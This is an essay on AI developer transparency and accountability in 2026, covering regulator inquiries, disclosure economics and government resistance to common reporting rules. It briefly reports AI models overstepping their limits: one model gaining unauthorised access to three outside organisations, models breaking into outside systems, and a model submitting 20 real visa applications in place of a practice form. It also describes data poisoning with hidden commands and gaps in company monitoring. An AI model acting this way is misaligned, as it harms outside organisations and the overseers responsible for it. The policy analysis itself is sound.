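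Although lawyers had not settled the question, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models. The request to Anthropic followed a separate incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

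California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The state had received no mandatory report of the incident. If the case goes ahead, California can demand internal records and question employees under oath, which would give it far more information than an incident report under SB 53. But a lawsuit is a poor way to discover an incident, because the state has to know about the incident before it can sue.

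### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

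The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was their job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share, since an evaluator with deep access may see unreleased models, customers' data and security flaws. But it can also use a confidentiality policy to punish someone for being candid. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

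Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they expose a weakness in outside evaluation. Evaluators rely on employees to explain internal systems and to mention problems the evaluators didn't ask about. If employees are unsure what they may say, evaluators will learn less, and readers of their reports won't be able to tell what is missing. SB 53's whistleblower protection may not help, because the law does not list evaluators such as METR as recipients. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator on what staff may share would reduce the uncertainty, especially if staff could also speak to the evaluator without a manager present.

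### The FTC's demands

In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

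The FTC has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, even without a new AI law. A company that misleads customers about its product can violate the law even if it wasn't required to make the statement, so a false claim in a voluntary system card could have legal consequences. But a company can reduce this risk by promising less, and the FTC can't easily treat silence as deception.

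The inquiry gives the FTC access to records that no researcher or journalist could demand, but the agency generally keeps such material confidential while it investigates, and it may close a case without publishing what it learned.

### From information to consequence

In Bovens's account of accountability, a developer has to inform someone, answer their questions, and face a judgement that can have consequences. The first two steps currently work better than the third.

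The European summaries show that the threat of a fine gets developers to produce a document but is not enough to make it useful. OpenAI left out the domain names requested in the template, and its summary was still online three months later. If the AI Office accepts that summary, other developers have little reason to write better ones. If it rejects the summary, most leading companies will probably have to revise theirs, since the AI Accountability Lab graded them similarly low.

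Regulators can also demand information instead of relying on what companies choose to publish, as the AI Office and the FTC both did within months of the summer's incidents. But the public sees very little of these exchanges and has to trust that the regulators are asking the right questions.

None of these inquiries has yet led to a penalty. The FTC is still gathering evidence, the Commission has not opened a formal investigation into the break-in, and California's lawsuit is only weeks old. Cases against large companies usually take years, so the lack of penalties does not show that the system has failed. But the leading developers replace their main models every few months, so a ruling may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

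METR, an evaluator with no legal power, prompted the fastest correction. It told OpenAI about gaps in the company's monitoring, and OpenAI closed at least one of them by the time METR published its report or soon after. This worked because OpenAI had let the researchers in and was willing to act. METR cannot compel a company that is unwilling to do either, even though such a company most needs checking.

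Maximum penalties also differ enormously between jurisdictions. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Under California's SB 53, the same company would pay at most $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general would first have to prove the violation, probably with evidence from an employee, a lawsuit or another regulator.

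## Why do companies withhold information?

Penalties for poor disclosure are still rare, so developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Some have explained their decisions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where companies can say why they left a question unanswered. Readers can compare these reasons with what other companies disclosed.

### The reasons companies give

Wan and colleagues report that in the 2025 edition, Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the 100 questions, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 questions, and Google did so for 30.

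In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gave the same answer about the public datasets it used, the total amount of data, the mix of languages and the techniques for processing the data. On licensed data, it added that naming its sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", which is an argument that disclosure would do little good rather than that it would do harm.

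Google gives more specific reasons in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. On training data, it is mainly worried about data poisoning, in which someone plants text on a website or in a public dataset that a developer is likely to collect, so that the finished model makes errors or follows a hidden command. A detailed list of sources would show attackers where to plant the text. Google also mentions privacy attacks, in which someone tries to work out what personal information the data contained.

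Google is concerned that competitors could combine its training compute figure with other facts to reconstruct its approach. Compute is roughly six times active parameters times training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these numbers can estimate the third. For example, a model with 500 billion active parameters that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would have trained on about 20 trillion tokens. Google also says that attackers could use such facts to find security weaknesses.

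Google treats the cost of its model as confidential because disclosing it could reveal research investments and product plans. It argues that precise and consistent measurement of energy use and carbon emissions is "not technically feasible yet" and that no standard method exists. It gives total water use for its data centres and offices, about 24 billion litres in 2023, but no figure for the model.

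Preparing a report also takes work, and one company that declined to take part told the researchers its team was too busy. Another said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses.

xAI has taken the trade-secret argument to court. It challenged AB 2013, California's law on training data, arguing that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its training methods and violate its right to free speech. A federal district court has upheld the law's core requirements and the case is continuing, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

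### Copyright lawsuits

Wan and colleagues name copyright litigation as an incentive to withhold information about training data, although the reasons they collected from Google do not include the risk of a lawsuit. The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic shows how expensive a copyright case can be.

Authors sued Anthropic for downloading books from pirate libraries to train Claude. On 20 July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a settlement of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each. American law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, with a usual minimum of $750, and the owner does not have to prove a loss. The total for these works would have been about $362 million at $750 each and $72 billion at the maximum. A company that publishes a list of the books it used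 can't know how much a court would award for each one.

The case also shows how valuable a list of titles is to copyright owners. The settlement covers only works on a list of books that Anthropic had downloaded, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91% of them. The authors' lawyers learned the facts mostly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Secrecy didn't protect Anthropic in the end, but the authors had to sue to find out what the company had taken.

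The settlement is a weaker reason for secrecy at companies that obtained their books legally. Judge William Alsup ruled earlier in the case that companies may train on books they bought, but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). IBM, for example, told Stanford CRFM that it removes data from websites on a blocklist of known sources of pirated or harmful material. This lets it name its datasets with less fear of a lawsuit.

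Even a careful company faces some risk, because the law is unsettled. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the settlement set no precedent for other companies, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against it. The agreement also leaves authors free to sue Anthropic over what its models produce and over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. A developer that expects to win such cases would still have to pay to defend them.

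### The economics of staying silent

If companies that obtained their data legally can easily disclose it, companies that stay silent should look suspect. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a general version of this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and that any firm can prove its quality for free. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay 50, the average. Firms above 50 can get a better price by proving their quality, so they do. The silent firms now range from 0 to 50, and buyers pay them 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then disclose too, which lowers the price for the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues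 until every firm except the worst has disclosed.

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, for example because competitors learn from it. Call the cost c, and suppose that firms with quality below some level t stay silent. Buyers then pay t/2 for a silent firm's product. A firm exactly at t gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. At the cut-off, the two are equal:

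t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that stay silent | What buyers pay a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All of them | 50 |

If disclosure costs 30, a firm with a quality of 59 would keep 29 after disclosing but gets 30 by staying silent. When it stays silent, buyers can't distinguish it from a firm with a quality of 5, even though it is better than most of its competitors. Silence is therefore a bad sign on average, but buyers can infer little from it about any single firm.

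### Where AI departs from the models

These models make four assumptions that don't fit AI well: that buyers know the firm has the information, believe what it discloses, agree on what counts as good, and pay less when it discloses nothing.

Buyers often can't tell whether a developer has the information. Some companies that did not disclose train-test overlap may have found an embarrassing amount, and others may never have measured it. Buyers also have little reason to believe what a developer does disclose, because the industry has no routine audit of such figures. A developer with a good record therefore gains less by publishing it.

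Companies may withhold a fact because the people who care about it are not their customers. A chatbot subscriber may not mind how much water the developer used or what it paid its data workers, so the developer can stay silent on these subjects without lowering its price. Disclosing training data is more likely to prompt a lawsuit from an author whose book was used than to win that author as a customer.

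Many customers also don't notice what a company leaves out, and when every leading developer withholds the same fact, none looks worse than the others. Business customers look more closely, which fits the higher scores of the companies that sell mainly to them.

Companies do disclose where the assumptions hold better. Far more of them published results on capabilities than on risks. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could make lawsuits more likely.

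In the simple version of Verrecchia's model, every firm also has the same disclosure cost. In AI, the developers with the best methods probably have the most to lose by disclosing. Suppose disclosure costs 10 for firms with quality below 80 and 60 for all others. If the top firms stay silent, so do the firms below 54, and buyers pay 44 for a silent firm's product, which is the average quality across both groups. A firm at 54 gets 44 whether or not it discloses, and even a firm at 100 would keep only 40 after disclosing. Only firms between 54 and 80 disclose, so a silent firm could be one of the worst or one of the best.

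The same costs can lead to a different outcome. If the top firms all disclose, buyers pay only 10 for a silent firm's product, so a firm whose product is worth 80 is better off disclosing and keeping 20 after costs. The top firms may therefore all disclose or all stay silent, depending on what buyers expect, but they earn more if they all stay silent. This could help explain why IBM and Writer disclose more about their models, which were cheap to train, than the leading developers do. It also suggests that a rule requiring all the top firms to disclose could last once buyers came to expect disclosure.

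### Do the reasons match what companies disclose?

The pattern of disclosure partly supports **trade secrecy** as a reason. The large rivals in the Frontier Model Forum disclosed much less than other companies about how they build models, but slightly more about how people use them. Facts about data and compute would help a competitor more than a usage policy would. Large companies also have more staff to write policies, which helps explain why these five ranked in the middle.

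But companies in similar positions often disagree about what they need to hide. Google and Amazon are both large cloud companies with closed models and similar total scores, yet Google earned ten points that Amazon did not, and Amazon earned eight that Google did not. It is harder to argue that competition forced a company to keep quiet on those 18 questions when its rival disclosed enough to earn the point.

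Startups scored no lower than established companies on disclosing information about compute, even though most startups depend almost entirely on their models and might be expected to guard this information more closely than companies that also sell other things. Startups earned 21% of the compute points and established companies 19%, excluding the easy question of who provides the compute. Without Writer and IBM, which earned every one of these points, the figures are 8% and 3%. The groups are too small to prove much about whether companies with more at stake are more secretive.

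**Reverse engineering.** Competitors try to copy leading models, but they don't need the developer's reports to do it. In February 2026, Google reported that someone had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times, apparently to train a cheaper copy on its answers (Ars Technica, *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*, 2026). A published compute figure would have added little to what the copier could learn from those answers. It would help a competitor more with planning, such as deciding how large a model to train next.

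**Data poisoning** is a good reason to withhold a detailed list of websites, especially if the developer will collect data from them again. It is a poor reason to withhold totals, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens or that 80% of its documents were in English. Google wrote that it does not disclose the size of its data or the mix of languages, and gave no reason. In July 2026, it filled in an EU summary for a Gemini model that gives data sizes in broad bands (Google, 2026). OpenAI had earned no points for data size in the index, but its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also reports more than a million hours of audio and between 10,000 and a million hours of video.

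Google and Anthropic also described how they protect their models' weights from theft in enough detail to earn that point. Both companies withheld other information on security or competitive grounds, but Wan and colleagues take these disclosures as a sign that companies can reveal some security measures with little or no loss of security.

The lack of a standard method for calculating environmental figures is a real problem. Meta reported that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases by one method and zero by another that gave it credit for buying clean electricity. In 2024, AI21 gave a range of 2 to 300 tonnes for its model. A ranking based on such figures would mean little. Companies can solve this by doing what Meta did, which was to publish both numbers and name the methods so that readers can choose the one they need.

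A standard method for measuring energy use might not be enough to persuade Google to disclose its own. Google is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum and endorses the Forum's published method for measuring training compute, but it still doesn't disclose its training compute.

Anyone who knows the type of chip can also work out a model's training compute from its energy use. For example, dividing IBM's 757 megawatt-hours by 0.91 kilowatts per chip, including overheads, gives about 832,000 chip-hours, which can be converted into training compute. A company that wants to hide its compute therefore has a reason to hide its energy use too. It could avoid this problem by publishing one yearly energy total for all its models.

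**The work of reporting** is a plausible obstacle for small developers, but it does not explain why large ones withhold information. Wan and colleagues thank seven people at Google and two at AI21 for their help with the index, yet AI21 scored much higher. More people may have worked on either report, but Google clearly had the staff to answer, and it often used its report to explain why it would not.

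One company that did not take part considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for developers that focus on businesses. But the three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses.

### Does IBM's example apply to the most capable models?

IBM's answers were probably cheaper to give than OpenAI's or Google's would be, and not only because its model was small.

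Much of IBM's data was already public. Four of the five largest sources it listed, including FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, were datasets competitors could also download, and the fifth was data IBM had crawled from the web. IBM made some of its synthetic data with models from Mistral and Microsoft. A leading developer may depend much more on data it licensed, commissioned or generated itself, and a full description of that data could save competitors years of experiments.

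IBM also has less to lose if a competitor copies its model, because it sells other software, hardware and consulting. A copy could threaten most of the revenue of a company whose main product is its model. IBM also uses its model's transparency to win business customers.

DeepSeek is a better test of whether a strong competitor can disclose its model's design. It published details of its model's design and training that other companies could learn from, and it remained an important developer. But a hedge fund owns DeepSeek, so it may need revenue from its models less than OpenAI does. DeepSeek also disclosed little about where its data came from, so its example doesn't show that a leading developer could safely disclose that.

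The leading companies have sometimes disclosed information voluntarily despite the competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic did with its statement about training compute and OpenAI did with its pretraining loss. Both published summaries that reveal much less than the figures for a single model would.

IBM's example therefore applies best to facts that don't help anyone build a competing model, such as the pay and location of data workers, the names of outside testers, major government contracts and the results of risk tests. It applies less well to exact architecture, data mixtures and filtering methods. The leading developers have a reasonable argument against publishing those, though not necessarily against disclosing them to a regulator.

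### Which facts could companies report privately?

Most of the reasons companies give are about competitors, criminals or people who might sue. These reasons can justify withholding a fact from the public without justifying withholding it from a regulator or auditor who must keep it confidential.

| Reason | What a company could fairly keep from the public | Does it justify secrecy toward a regulator? |
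|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Exact compute, architecture and data methods | No, if the regulator can keep them safe |
| Data poisoning | Detailed lists of sources it will use again | No |
| Theft of the model | Details of its defences | Partly; officials could inspect them on site |
| Copyright lawsuits | Little, though the law's uncertainty makes disclosure costly | No |
| No standard method | Nothing, if it can estimate the figure and explain the method | No |
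| Cost of reporting | Minor details, if the developer is small | No, but a shorter form may be fair |

IBM already combines public and private disclosure. It published the names of its datasets but not the data itself, because some licences restrict distribution. It gave Schellman, the firm that audited it for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, direct access to the data. An auditor with that access could check a claim about the data without publishing any of it.

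Companies can still object to private reporting. A regulator's systems could be hacked, or an official could leave to work for a competitor. Even if the regulator is careful, sharing the most sensitive facts, such as how a company protects its model weights, creates another place from which they could leak. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the records at the company and taking away only their conclusions.

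Copyright is harder to handle privately. A confidential list of books would help an author only if the regulator acted on it or let her check whether her book was on it. The search tool that Shen and colleagues describe would let her check without publishing the whole list. But every match could lead to a claim, so the companies with the most legal exposure would probably resist the tool too. Companies understandably want to avoid lawsuits, but that is a weak reason for the law to keep authors from learning whether they have a case.

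Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which cannot create trust on its own. The case for private reporting is therefore strongest for exact technical details and much weaker for totals, test results and incidents. It is weakest for facts that a company withholds without giving a reason, as Google did with its model's training time and how it divided compute between teams.

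## Why do governments resist common reporting rules?

Many of the reasons companies give for secrecy don't apply to private reports to a regulator. Governments would then have to agree on what companies report and which regulators see it. Some have refused to sign far less demanding texts.

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement whose aims included open, transparent and safe AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The statement was not binding and did not require developers to report anything, so the refusals are better evidence of the two governments' views on international rules than of their views on disclosure. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was also voluntary.

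### The United States abroad

In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The administration also objects to international bodies making the rules. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US rejected their attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

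The US has since asked other governments to hold back too. It planned to press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The request came before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026. At a meeting of commerce ministers in North Carolina, American officials also asked members to avoid new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Company leaders supported the officials, TechRadar reported in *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

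### The fight over state laws

American developers already have reporting duties under state law. The administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override, or "preempt", those laws.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | The order did not itself repeal any state law |
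| June 2026 | A draft House bill proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Congress has not passed it |

The December order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. So the administration has been willing, at least on paper, to consider a single national reporting rule.

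The June draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws and introduced federal checks in their place. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. California's SB 53, which the draft would have frozen, requires no routine audit, so the draft was stricter on this point. House Democrats nevertheless opposed it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

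The usual argument for federal preemption of state AI laws is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. This worry is reasonable for AI law as a whole but weaker for frontier reporting, because New York changed its definitions to bring them close to California's. The privacy group EPIC, which opposes preemption, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

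Companies have lobbied on both sides of the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws, arguing that they could help China by burdening American developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that launched that August with more than $100 million and favours a single, light national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards.

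The state laws still stand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

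### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks of each company. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord does not require companies to share any of this information with the government or the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", though *Trump's AI "constitution"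 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the text leaves room for later laws.

Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant partly to prevent "overregulation" (AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)). It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and its leaders are national intelligence director Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon official Emil Michael and personnel director Scott Kupor (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

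The task force's first case concerned reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that during tests in May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Michael in charge of designing a way for them to do so. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

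At that meeting the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Officials have since disagreed, or changed their minds, about how to get companies to report. Michael threatened to use export controls against developers that don't cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). But on 12 November, task force officials suggested that federal agencies be more lenient with companies that report serious cyber incidents and limit penalties for at least the next 12 months. An unnamed official said the old enforcement thresholds could discourage companies from sharing important information (金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件*,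 2026).

Companies that expect a fine for every report will look for reasons not to file, but removing all penalties would give them less reason to prevent the next incident. The suggested leniency also doesn't help the public unless the government publishes what it learns.

Trump's statements on AI regulation have moved back and forth. In September, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he did not want to lose the American lead over China (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations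 that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

These positions are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary promises like the accord. Vice President Vance had likewise said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the administration regulates strictly when it expects a rule to slow China. In the days before the Shenzhen speech, it issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips at data centres in five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, to keep Chinese companies from using the chips remotely.

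### China: reports to the state

At the same summit, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety and for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported a role for the UN and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai.

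China's government can support global AI governance without accepting common rules for public reporting. It mostly proposes that governments cooperate and help poorer countries build AI. It also stresses national sovereignty and respect for each country's laws. Under Chinese law, companies submit most of the information about a chatbot to officials before launch. A call for "transparency" in a UN text would not oblige those officials to publish a company's filing.

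Chinese law could also hinder foreign checks. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the EU's AI Office asked DeepSeek for its training records, the company might first need permission from Beijing. Officials could refuse for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as protecting personal data or hiding which content the state told the company to filter.

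### The EU and the UK

The EU has the strictest reporting rules for foundation models, but European companies have pressed it to relax them. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that regulation was holding back the continent's technology companies. In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, including the duties on general-purpose models. Mistral still prepared to follow the rules by signing the Code of Practice that month.

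The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models. In its simplification proposal that November, it instead proposed delaying rules on high-risk uses, until as late as December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring. It also proposed that companies no longer have to register certain systems in a public database if they judge them not to be high-risk. The pressure has therefore weakened disclosure about how businesses use AI more than disclosure about how developers build it.

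Some of the pressure comes from the US government. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminate against American technology companies. The European Commission has to weigh each AI fine against the risk of a trade dispute over goods such as cars or wine.

The UK denied that it was following the US when it declined to sign the Paris statement, and it gave different reasons. A government spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. The first objection is an argument for a more detailed agreement.

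British policy since then has favoured private access over public reports. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and no British law requires a developer to publish a safety framework. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they used. The government resisted because its consultation on copyright was unfinished, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed with a government promise to report on the subject instead of a disclosure requirement. The government could have accepted the requirement if it had wanted only more practical clarity, so the wish to attract AI companies probably mattered too.

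### Countries outside the main forums

Most governments have never had the chance to refuse common reporting rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that seven countries had joined all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it compared, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had joined none. Indonesia is doubly affected, because its companies can't file reports under the G7's Hiroshima process and its data centres fall under the new American chip rule.

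Some governments also lack the staff to use the reports. A ministry with two or three AI specialists can't read a 200-page system card for each new model, and it may have no way to test whether the card's claims hold in the country's languages. Such a country could gain more from a common standard than the US would, because it has less power to demand answers on its own. It may still object to a standard that others wrote, especially if filing is expensive for its small developers.

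India has the capacity to regulate AI but has chosen to do so only lightly. Its November 2025 guidelines relied on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI act.

### Separating the motives

Governments usually give several reasons at once for resisting common reporting rules. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask which rules a government would accept if it had only one of them.

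| Motive | What the government would accept | Evidence that the motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind a rival | Strict rules that also bind the rival | Trump's condition about China |
| Protecting national firms | Rules that cost its own firms little, at home or abroad | US requests to the G20; the European call for a pause |
| Military and intelligence secrecy | Strict commercial rules with exemptions | The UK's security objection in Paris |
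| Sovereignty | Matching national rules without an international authority | US statements at the UN; China's initiative |
| Disagreement about what to report | A common form on some subjects only | Different priorities in Chinese, European and American rules |

Secrecy alone does not adequately explain why governments reject common rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security but still requires reports on commercial models. The line between military and commercial systems is becoming harder to draw, though, because armed forces buy the same models as everyone else. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An adversary could use a detailed public report on a model's hacking skills to learn what the American military can do with it. This risk justifies keeping some test results private, but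 it does not justify withholding data workers' pay or the energy used in training.

Even governments that trust each other completely could disagree about what developers should report. Chinese officials check whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, the EU's public summary is largely about copyright, and the American task force is most interested in models that break into computer systems. Priorities also differ within the US. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which few existing laws require.

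### A two-state example

Fear of a rival can lead to two quite different situations. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to require strict reports from their developers. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- s is the safety benefit that a country gets from each country with strict rules, including itself. Here s = 4.
- k is the cost of complying, here 2.
- r is what a country loses if it is strict while its rival is lax, here 3.
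- g is what a country gains if it is lax while its rival is strict, for example because its developers learn from the rival's reports.

The table gives A's payoff for two values of g. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| A | B | Formula | If g = 3 | If g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 2s − k | 6 | 6 |
| Lax | Strict | s + g | 7 | 5 |
| Strict | Lax | s − k − r | −1 | −1 |
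| Lax | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If g = 3, A prefers lax rules whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B is strict, and 0 instead of −1 if B is lax. B reasons the same way, so both choose lax rules and get 0, although both would get 6 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side does better by breaking its own. An agreement would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than 1 for it.

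If g = 1, A still prefers lax rules when B is lax, but now prefers strict rules when B is strict, because 6 is more than 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries would adopt strict rules if each were confident that the other would.

If p is the probability that B adopts strict rules, A expects a payoff of 6p − (1 − p) from strict rules and 5p from lax ones, so strict rules are better for A when p is above one half. If A feared falling behind much more, with r = 7, its payoff from being strict alone would be −5, and p would have to be above five-sixths. Fear of falling behind a rival can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides want.

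More generally, if B is strict, A wants strict rules when s > k + g, and if B is lax, A wants them when s > k + r. In a third situation, both governments see almost no benefit in reporting. With s = 0.5, strict rules in both countries would give each a payoff of −1, so no assurance would persuade either government to adopt them.

### Which case fits the evidence?

The EU seems to prefer strict rules whatever others do. It passed the AI Act without waiting for the US or China. It has few developers of leading models, so its r may be small. If r = 1 and g = 1, strict rules give the EU 1 instead of 0 when others are lax, and 6 instead of 5 when others are strict.

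The American evidence is mixed. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that even a small lead is worth a great deal, which makes g large and suggests a prisoner's dilemma. The later remark about guardrails fits an assurance game better, because it made American restraint conditional on China not getting far ahead. Company leaders have also shown signs of conditional restraint. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. But their agreement was about the pace of development rather than reporting rules, and agreeing in public commits them to little.

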